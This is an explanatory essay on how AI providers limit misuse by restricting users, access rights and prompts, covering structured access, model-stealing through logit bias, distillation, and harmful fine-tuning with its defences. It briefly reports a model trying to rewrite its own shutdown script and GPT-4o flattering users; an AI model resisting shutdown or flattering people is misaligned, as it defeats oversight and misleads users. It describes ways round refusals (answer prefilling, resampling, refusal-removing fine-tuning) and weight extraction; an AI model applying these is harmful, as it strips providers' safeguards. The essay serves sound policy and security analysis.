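# Limiting misuse of language models by restricting users, access rights and prompts

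## Hosted models and the three things a provider can restrict

A language model that helps a programmer find a bug can also help someone write malware or a fraudulent email. Companies that develop these models try to limit such misuse, but how much they can do depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can decide who may use it, which operations they may perform on it and which requests it will answer. If the company instead lets anyone download the model, it cannot control any of these for the downloaded copies.

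That file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, and the weights are the product of that spending. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer and can change it by fine-tuning, which alters the weights through further training on new examples.

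A provider hosts a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting people use the model remotely. Some users type into a chat application, while others connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). In both cases the user's text goes to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. The provider can therefore check the account, block a request before it reaches the model, filter the answer, keep a log, and close the account later. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, meaning the network with its weights, from the larger system built around it. Filters and account checks belong to the system, so a person who obtains the weights gets the model without them.

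### What safety training changes

One safeguard is in the weights themselves. After training a model on an enormous body of text, developers train it again on examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. This safety training usually doesn't remove what the model learned before.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for the effect inside the models. They gave a model a false sentence, such as one that puts Seattle in France, and replaced its internal activations, one position at a time, with activations recorded from a matching true sentence. If a replacement pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that position helped to carry the fact. The maps of these positions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after its later training were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets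 of statements. However, the internal pattern associated with refusing differed between the two versions.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to dangerous knowledge than simple geography does, because it studies questions that models decline to answer. The questions concern contested social values, such as gender equality, and the paper compares the models' answers with opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In one model, OLMo 32B, the refusal rate on the most sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive training stages. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. When the researchers suppressed the internal refusal signal, the model produced the answer it had already encoded.

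Neither team tested weapons recipes, and the evidence for those is cruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. This would hardly work if safety training had deleted the material. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, which the report describes as promising for broad fields of knowledge. They can also try to suppress it afterwards with "unlearning" algorithms, but these have so far been hard to make robust. Most models, though, can still produce the material they are trained to refuse, and someone who can change the weights can train the refusal away (harmful fine-tuning).

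### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice of giving people controlled interaction with an AI system instead of a copy of its weights. Structured access aims to prevent people from using the system harmfully, intentionally or not, and from getting around its restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. The first aim depends on the second, because a user who can retrain a model can remove the rules built into it. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order apply a similar principle when they screen customers' requests.

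Shevlane argues against publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part, because information about how to run a model does not divide neatly into good uses and bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Withholding the code blocked good and bad uses alike, and any user who found a substitute online could do everything with the model. Published information also spreads, and nobody can take it back. A hosted service avoids both problems because the developer can forbid some uses while allowing others, and can change the rules later.

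One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets each user act freely but gives them no say over what others do with it. Structured access is therefore compatible with outside oversight, but companies might not accept that oversight.

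### The GPT-3 interface

Shevlane's main example came from OpenAI. In 2019 the company had released GPT-2 in stages, small versions first, and published the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable successor, in-house. In June 2020 it announced an API in "private beta", for which customers had to apply.

After OpenAI approved a customer, any application the customer built on GPT-3 had to pass a production review before it could go live. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who its end users were and what its maker planned to do about misuse. Reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was. They worried most about tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. Shevlane reports that a chatbot limited to mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. OpenAI also said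 it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns).

Commercial motives were part of the arrangement from the beginning. The first reason OpenAI gave for not releasing the model openly was revenue. The second was the expense of running so large a model, which would have shut out smaller businesses, and the third was the ability to respond to misuse. Shevlane adds in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that laboratories may also want to keep a competitive edge. Profit and caution favoured the same design here, so the GPT-3 case is weak evidence of what a company does when the two conflict.

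Misuse is hard to predict, but a provider that hosts its model can correct its mistakes as it goes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse its models. The company had prepared above all for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's output to prevent long propaganda articles, then found in a pilot study that such limits had little effect on violations.

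In November 2021, OpenAI dropped its waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting progress on safeguards, which by then included a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications, and it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. By OpenAI's own account, tighter control over content and applications allowed it to loosen the rule about who could join, but the looser rule also brought in more customers.

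### Who is asking, what operation, what request

The GPT-3 arrangement combined controls that are easier to understand apart. Each answers a different question about a use of the model.

A trusted-user gate checks who someone is to decide which models or capabilities they may use. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two gates from June 2026. OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved, a step it called temporary, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Google likewise released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group that September, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026). Suppose that someone outside the approved group had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to shorten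 a cake recipe. The request is harmless and the operation is ordinary, so the gate would be the only reason to refuse. Checks on a customer's declared purpose also count as trusted-user gates, since the provider makes them before any request arrives.

An access right is permission to do a particular thing with a model, such as read its text output, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, fine-tune it or copy its weights. A provider can refuse an access right even when the customer is trustworthy and the message contains nothing dangerous. For example, a hospital that passes every identity check might ask for a copy of a hosted model's weights so that patient records never have to leave the building. The provider can still refuse, because once a copy leaves its servers, the provider can't supervise it or prevent someone from passing it on.

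A prompt restriction is a rule or mechanism that decides whether to serve a request based on the content of the request or its answer. The refusals that come from safety training are one such mechanism. Another is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. Suppose a verified, long-standing customer who uses only the chat window asks for ransomware and a note demanding payment from a school. The provider has already admitted this customer, and their access rights include reading text, so the content is the only ground for refusal.

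The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the field differently. It distinguishes access safeguards, which keep bad actors out of a system, from system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and adds maintenance safeguards, which keep both effective over time. It has no separate category for limits on operations. This section treats them separately because a provider may have good reason to let someone read a model's answers but not change its weights.

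### Five requesters

No single control deals well with everyone. Five requesters, all invented but none far-fetched, bring out the differences.

Suppose a hospital's security engineer finds a flaw in the scheduling server and asks a language model for working attack code to check that the repair holds. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. An attacker could type the same words, so the provider would need to know something about the engineer to tell them apart.

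An anonymous amateur with bad intent asks for the same code from a free account registered with a throwaway email address. The amateur has little skill or money and needs the model to write most of the code, so a plain refusal may be enough to stop the attempt.

A well-funded group works through accounts stolen from verified customers, so its members look just like the hospital engineer in the provider's records. They can split a project across many accounts and carry on after the provider closes one of them. Hosting still helps against opponents with resources. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

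A rival developer can try to copy the model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The original provider's rules don't apply to the copy. Each question is innocent on its own, so any sign of the rival's purpose would be in the pattern and volume of its requests. Shevlane, who discusses this as "model stealing", suggests quotas on how often each user may query the model.

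The last requester has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and runs it at home or on a rented server. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Supporters of open release also accept this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself, starts from the premise that the original developer can no longer control access, monitor use or roll back a release. It adds that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so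 the danger from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Websites that distribute models can also remove a download page, which puts off casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it somewhere else.

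## Access rights: which operations on a model a user may perform

An engineer with a copy of a model's weights can do far more with it than someone typing into a chat window, and a provider can grant many levels of access between the two. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access rights into five groups: sampling (sending prompts and receiving output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internal numbers, modifying those numbers while the model runs, and "meta" access to things around the model, such as its training data or sibling models of other sizes.

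Bucknall and Trager had researchers in mind and did not rank these groups. For limiting misuse a ranking is useful, and it runs roughly from the weakest right to the strongest:

1. Reading the text that the model writes.
2. Writing the system prompt, the standing instructions for a whole conversation.
3. Changing the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of words.
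4. Starting the model's answer, so that it continues from words the user supplied.
5. Seeing output probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is.
6. Seeing the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.
7. Fine-tuning the model through the provider's service.
8. Reading activations and gradients, the numbers that arise inside the network as it runs or learns.
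9. Holding the weights.

Bucknall and Trager's scheme, which predates models that write out long reasoning, classes the first six rights as sampling. The order in the middle is loose because different rights are useful to different attackers. Holding the weights clearly belongs last, because whoever has them can do everything else on the list.

### Steering the text

Every user needs to read the model's output, and many harmful uses, such as writing fraudulent emails, require no other access. Reading output is also enough for much safety testing. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought there was still plenty to learn from inputs and outputs alone, though a careful experiment can require more answers than a university can afford.

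Businesses write system prompts to turn a general model into a particular product, such as a bank's assistant that discusses only accounts. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes these prompts as instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user's messages contain. An attacker who can write system prompts gets the same authority and can use it to present a harmful task as the model's ordinary job. Providers still grant this right widely because so many products depend on it. Anthropic has extended it. Its *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 accepts new system instructions partway through a conversation, which Claude Opus 4.7 rejected.

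A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, controlled by sampling settings, picks one. When the "temperature" setting is zero, the procedure always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures give improbable ones a better chance. Testers vary the temperature to see the full range of a model's behaviour, and writers vary it for style. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who used GPT-4.1 for role play and world-building called the setting very important and complained of losing it with GPT-5. The risk is that someone who draws many answers at unusual settings may get one that the model would otherwise rarely give, because safety training makes a refusal likely but not certain.

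Anthropic gradually withdrew the right to change sampling settings. In August 2023, its customers could set the temperature, as well as top-k and top-p, which cut off improbable tokens. By October 2025, users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could set the temperature or top-p but not both, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 accept only the default values. Security may not be the motive; a developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI's newer models adjust these settings automatically.

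The fourth right, starting the answer, lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer. The model continues from there because it produces each token from all the text before it. Programmers used this to fix the format of an answer, for example by supplying the bracket that opens a data file. An attacker can supply a sentence that already agrees to a harmful request, which makes a refusal a less natural continuation. In 2024 Anthropic's *Upgrading to the Messages API* still explained the method, under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". Claude Fable 5.2, which developers in late 2026 can use without special approval, returns an error if a customer tries this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* suggests using the system prompt as a substitute. That probably serves programmers nearly as well, and attackers lose a way around the model's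 refusals.

### Output probabilities and the stolen layer

Some interfaces return each token along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. Developers use these probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and researchers need them to compute standard measures of how well it predicts text. An attacker can use them to tell whether a new wording brought the model slightly closer to complying, even when the text alone shows only a refusal.

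They can also give away part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of the computation, which has the form

*z* = *W* × *g*(*p*).

Here *p* is the prompt, and *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers that the layers before the last compute from it. *W* is the last layer, a table of weights with *h* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result *z* is a list of scores, one per token, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the width of the model, was between 4,096 and 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA models of the time.

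Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns. If someone collects more than *h* lists from random prompts, the later ones will be combinations of the earlier ones, so *h* is the number of lists after which new ones add nothing. When the researchers tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, new lists stopped adding anything after 2,048, the model's true width. The same calculation also recovers *W*, but with its columns combined in unknown proportions.

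Commercial interfaces did not return the full list of token scores. OpenAI's returned scores for at most the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. This function is called logit bias. By combining the two functions over many queries, the researchers reconstructed the full lists. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the entire last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The layers' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed publicly. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200. The researchers estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000 but did not do so, and they kept the width secret at OpenAI's request.

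One layer is a small part of a model and can't run by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it, and no immediate practical consequence of extracting this one. But their attack was the first to take exact weights from a commercial language model through its public interface, and it needed only two convenience functions.

The team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most of the possible fixes have drawbacks for honest customers. Removing logit bias means customers can no longer use it to keep a model's output within set bounds, and adding random noise to the scores can make the model less useful. A milder fix bars customers from using logit bias in a request that also returns scores. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't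 prevent it, because an attacker can still recover the scores slowly using logit bias alone.

OpenAI has since removed the probabilities themselves from many of its newer models. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support them, although one participant still got some from GPT-5.1. The developer who started another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, had used them for confidence scores and lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. A reply dates the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It is hard to tell how much the fear of theft contributed to the change. Neither Anthropic nor Google offered output probabilities when Bucknall and Trager checked in August 2023, but Carlini and colleagues list Google among the providers that offered them by the time of their attack.

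### Distillation, the hard case

A provider can stop returning output probabilities because most customers never look at them, but it still has to return text. Text alone is enough for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers. Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that this had already become a cheap way to give a weaker model some of a stronger one's abilities, and cited the chatbots Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna from that spring. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) also mentions an ordinary use of distillation, in which a developer transfers what a large model has learned to a much smaller one.

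Distillation does not recover the original weights, but the rival does not need them. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for fidelity, where the copy behaves like the original on every input, from attacks that aim for accuracy, where the copy performs as well in some domain. A company that wants a good programming assistant would need only accuracy. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their own, more exact kind of theft poses a greater threat than distillation.

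Each question in a distillation campaign can be innocent, so the provider has to look at quantity. Permission to read a thousand answers a week is in effect a different access right from permission to read ten million. A quota can enforce the difference, but quotas usually apply to accounts. If a provider allows each account 5,000 answers a day, a rival with 2,000 accounts can collect ten million a day while each account looks like a busy customer's. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page from late 2026, reports that illicit distillers do work through thousands of fake accounts. A per-account quota is therefore only as effective as the provider's checks on who opens accounts. Without those checks, a quota low enough to stop the rival would also stop a hospital that summarises thousands of letters a day.

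The sixth right, reading a model's reasoning, matters most here. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can read these steps to find the source of an error. The steps are also better training material for a rival than the answer, because they show how to reach it. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting now returns full reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they have to request it. Several of these models may also refuse to copy their reasoning into the answer, a prompt restriction that helps stop users from getting around the limit on access.

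Customers' software still receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and must send it back with each new message so the model can continue from it. Some users could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic now returns an error if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed, and discards reasoning that comes from an unrelated account. Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten long ones, and some have had to change their software. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial interest in preventing copies, which would give it reason to adopt the measure even if the danger were small.

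### Training the model and looking inside it

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model's behaviour while the weights stay on the provider's computers. A law firm might use one to teach a model its house style, and a safety tester might look for dangerous abilities that don't appear in normal use. An attacker can upload harmful examples to weaken the model's refusals. In August 2023, OpenAI offered fine-tuning for its older GPT-3 models, Anthropic considered individual requests, and Google did not offer it.

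None of the three let outside customers see a model's internals, such as its activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer, and researchers who try to explain how models work depend on them. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter a result. Developers need them for training, but an attacker can use them to calculate a prompt that defeats the safeguards instead of searching for one by trial and error.

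Withholding gradients only partly protects a hosted model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began on open-weight models. Attackers used their full access to those models to calculate prompts that also worked on the hosted ones. Activations are sensitive too, because, as Bucknall and Trager warn, someone who can read them comprehensively can work out the weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. That would be the worst outcome for a provider, because holding the weights is the only one of the nine rights it can't revoke.

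### What narrow rights cost outside researchers

The same limits apply to people who study models to find their faults. Casper and colleagues call access to inputs and outputs "black-box", access to some internal information "grey-box" and full access "white-box". They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send prompts can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but a failed search proves little because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

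Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers and hope to have tried the right questions. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than any number of matching answers, though Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

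Companies have resisted this view. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always be better than access to source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results describe how the real system behaves, whatever its design, and because this access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also accepts that some audits may need stronger rights, and considers which ones.

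Bucknall and Trager tried to measure what researchers lose when their access is restricted. Of 66 safety papers, 32 studied models to which the researchers had internal access, 22 studied openly available models, six used only an API, and six used a mixture. The search started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it probably overstates the share of insiders. Even so, none of the 44 papers on alignment or on the inner workings of models relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, seven of whom, all academics, said access was a main factor in which projects they pursued.

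Even when researchers can study a model, missing information about it can lead them to wrong conclusions. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular kind of safety training, and learned after publication that the company had not used that training on the model.

More recently, safeguards have made it harder for outside testers to measure a model. In August 2026, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* described tests in which Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores didn't measure Claude Fable 5 directly. The article adds that testing without the safeguards would measure a model that the public can't use, and that Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time.

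### An interface for research

Bucknall and Trager propose a research API that gives each project the least access it needs. A study of how often a model refuses requests needs only large amounts of text output. Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy requires output probabilities, and studying how fine-tuning affects refusals requires a fine-tuning service and an unaltered version for comparison. None of these studies requires a copy of the weights. The API would also keep old model versions available so that others could repeat experiments, and would give researchers more information about how each model was made. The most trusted researchers would get the more sensitive rights, perhaps after signing confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide on applications.

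Parts of this already exist. For example, when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, it let researchers apply for continued access, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. But the ordinary interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic have become more restrictive since 2023 about sampling settings and output probabilities. Researchers could once pay for these rights like any other customer, but now they need either an older model or special permission.

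Casper and colleagues want auditors to go further and examine the model's internals. They propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. For example, an auditor could write the analysis using a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, and have duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors.

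Such an interface is hard to design because, as the stolen layer shows, someone can work out weights by combining modest pieces of information. Whoever approves a study therefore has to consider everything the researcher could combine, including results from earlier studies. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate the objections.

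In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the programmes of six developers and found that the companies themselves decide who gets access. A company can therefore favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent intermediary decide instead, which would probably require governments to act. What researchers could do would still depend on which rights the intermediary could grant. Bucknall and Trager left activations and weights out of their proposed research API because they considered them too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. Under their proposal, outsiders who study the inner workings of models would still have to work mainly on open-weight ones.

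## Harmful fine-tuning and why it depends on access to weights

Two of the access rights, using a fine-tuning service and holding the weights, let a person change the model itself. In harmful fine-tuning, a person uses either one to remove a model's refusals or teach it dangerous skills. It uses the same procedure as the safety training that produced the refusals.

### One training step

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps. In each step a program runs the model on a few examples, measures how badly it predicts the desired answers, and changes every weight slightly according to the rule

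*w*′ = *w* − η × ∇*L*(*w*).

Here *w* is the list of old weights, which has billions of entries in a modern model, and *w*′ is the list of new ones. The loss *L* is a single number that is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. The gradient ∇*L* has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498.

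For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token in the example answer, averaged over the answer. Suppose an example answer complies with a harmful question, and after safety training the model gives the first word of that answer a probability of only 2%. The loss on this word is 3.9. If further training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to 100%, so the words that usually open a refusal must have become less likely.

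Fine-tuning uses the same update rule whatever the examples contain. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) use it with a loss that rewards refusals to make models more resistant to attack. An attacker with the weights can use it with a loss that rewards compliance.

Fine-tuning a model to answer some harmful questions also makes it more likely to answer others, because the same weights process every request. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier research that traced refusal in safety-trained models to a single pattern inside the network, which would explain why weakening refusal on a few topics weakens it generally. They add that attackers often fine-tune a model only to remove its refusals, not to teach it anything new. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that honest customers can also erode a model's refusals by accident when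 they fine-tune it on harmless, widely used datasets.

A model computes its answer as *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the text of the conversation and *w* is the model's weights. A prompt changes only *x*, so the next conversation starts from the same weights. Fine-tuning changes *w*, so it affects every later conversation with the model, including those of people who don't know about the training.

Some methods, such as LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that changes the model's behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, counts this as fine-tuning too. It excludes attacks that rely only on prompts, examples in the conversation or retrieved documents, because these update no parameters.

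### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating harmful fine-tuning as a problem of access has three premises:

1. A prompt does not change a model's weights.
2. Removing refusals for every later request requires changing the model.
3. Only someone who can write to the weights, or a service that does so for them, can make that change.

It follows that a user who can only send prompts cannot carry out harmful fine-tuning, however skilled they are. Each premise faces an objection.

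Prompts don't change a model's weights, but they can imitate some of the effects of training. A model tends to continue the pattern of examples in its prompt, so if a user fills the prompt with harmful questions and helpful answers, the model may behave for the rest of that conversation as though it had been fine-tuned. The effect ends with the conversation, but a user could write a program that adds the examples to every request, which would make the model seem permanently altered to anyone using the program. The provider of a hosted model would still receive the examples each time and could block them or close the account, whereas it doesn't see any requests when an attacker runs fine-tuned weights on their own computer.

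A model can in practice lose nearly all its refusals while its weights stay the same. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), working for the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but the researchers raised this to as much as 99.4% without any training.

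The premise still holds in a narrower form, which is that someone has to change the model before it will reliably answer a plain harmful request with no added text. This is enough for a company that hosts its model, because it can look for added text, and it can withhold the access right that the attack on Kimi needed, as Anthropic has done with its newest models. It is little help for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker who only wants answers may not need to train the model.

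Kuo and colleagues found much the same in models with special defences against harmful fine-tuning. Two simple attacks, neither of which involved training, raised the share of harmful answers from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. However, the stronger attack edited the weights directly. The other attack, which did not, raised the share by at most nine percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. These results are therefore stronger evidence that attackers don't need training than that they don't need access to the weights.

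Training can also teach a model things it doesn't know, but here too a prompt can sometimes replace training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using such material, and models that know a subject may likewise be better at it than models that don't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

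An attacker can alter a model without access to its weights by getting someone else to make the change unknowingly. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may hold the weights or upload examples to a fine-tuning service, which has its own safeguards and weaknesses. They may also slip harmful examples into data that another person will train on, or publish an adapter that others download and add to their models. The last two methods, which rely on a person authorized to change the model, are a serious danger for companies that train on outside data. They are less useful to someone who wants a model to help write ransomware, because the altered model belongs to the victim.

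The third premise remains true when a model is openly released, but it loses most of its practical value because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can change the weights. The argument therefore applies only to hosted models, which are protected from this attack as long as the provider keeps the weights secure from theft and doesn't let outsiders fine-tune them.

### What else a copy of the weights gives an attacker

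A downloaded copy of a model comes without the provider's filters, and if the provider publishes them too, a user can choose not to run them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI tested, with and without the provider's guardrails, whether a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. It tried in 40% of cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them. The test concerned loss of control, not misuse, but someone who downloads the weights gets the version without guardrails.

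The provider of an open-weight model can't correct its mistakes after release either. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

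Not every attacker needs to know how to train a model. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Once one capable team has removed a model's refusals and published the result, an ordinary user whom a refusal might have stopped on a hosted service only has to find the altered copy and a computer that can run it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

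Finally, a developer has to settle on a defence before release, and an attacker can then study the finished weights, choose the training examples and the loss, and decide how long to train. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and nobody else knows about it. On a hosted model, each attempt leaves a record that could help the provider prevent the next.

### Defences built into released weights

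Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning even when the attacker controls the training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen such defences and finds two broad strategies. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to keep the model from being harmful or keep it from being capable.

Twelve of the fifteen defences use anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. One of them, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal activations while training it to refuse, in the hope that it will still refuse after later changes. Another, RepNoise, pushes the activations associated with harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training can make little use of them.

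The other three use self-destruction, which lets an attacker make the model harmful but is meant to make it useless in the process. For example, SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful examples points against the gradient for ordinary tasks. A training step that improves harmful answers should then worsen performance on ordinary tasks. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful questions with fluent but unrelated text, so that an attacker who removes this behavior also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

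Several defences from both groups rehearse an attack during training. The developer minimises a loss of the form

*L*(*w*) = *L*align(*w*) + λ × *R*(*w*′),

where *w*′ now stands for the weights after a short simulated attack. *L*align keeps the released model safe and useful, *R* is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. In an anchoring defence, the penalty is high if the attacked model has become more harmful. In a self-destruction defence, it is high if the attacked model still works well on ordinary tasks.

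The weakness is that the simulation covers only one or a few steps, while a real attacker can take thousands. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the other designs are similarly limited, because they protect the model against changes of a certain size, or protect the activations it had when the developer built the defence. After release, nothing keeps the weights within the range where these protections work. An anchored model might start where the gradient for harmful examples is close to zero, so the first steps barely change it. But unless the gradient is exactly zero, the steps add up and can move the model to a point where learning is easy again.

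To test this, the team applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers, and ran this attack at three learning rates. This made 72 runs, and they added 12 on undefended models for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they tested the model on 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The team also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

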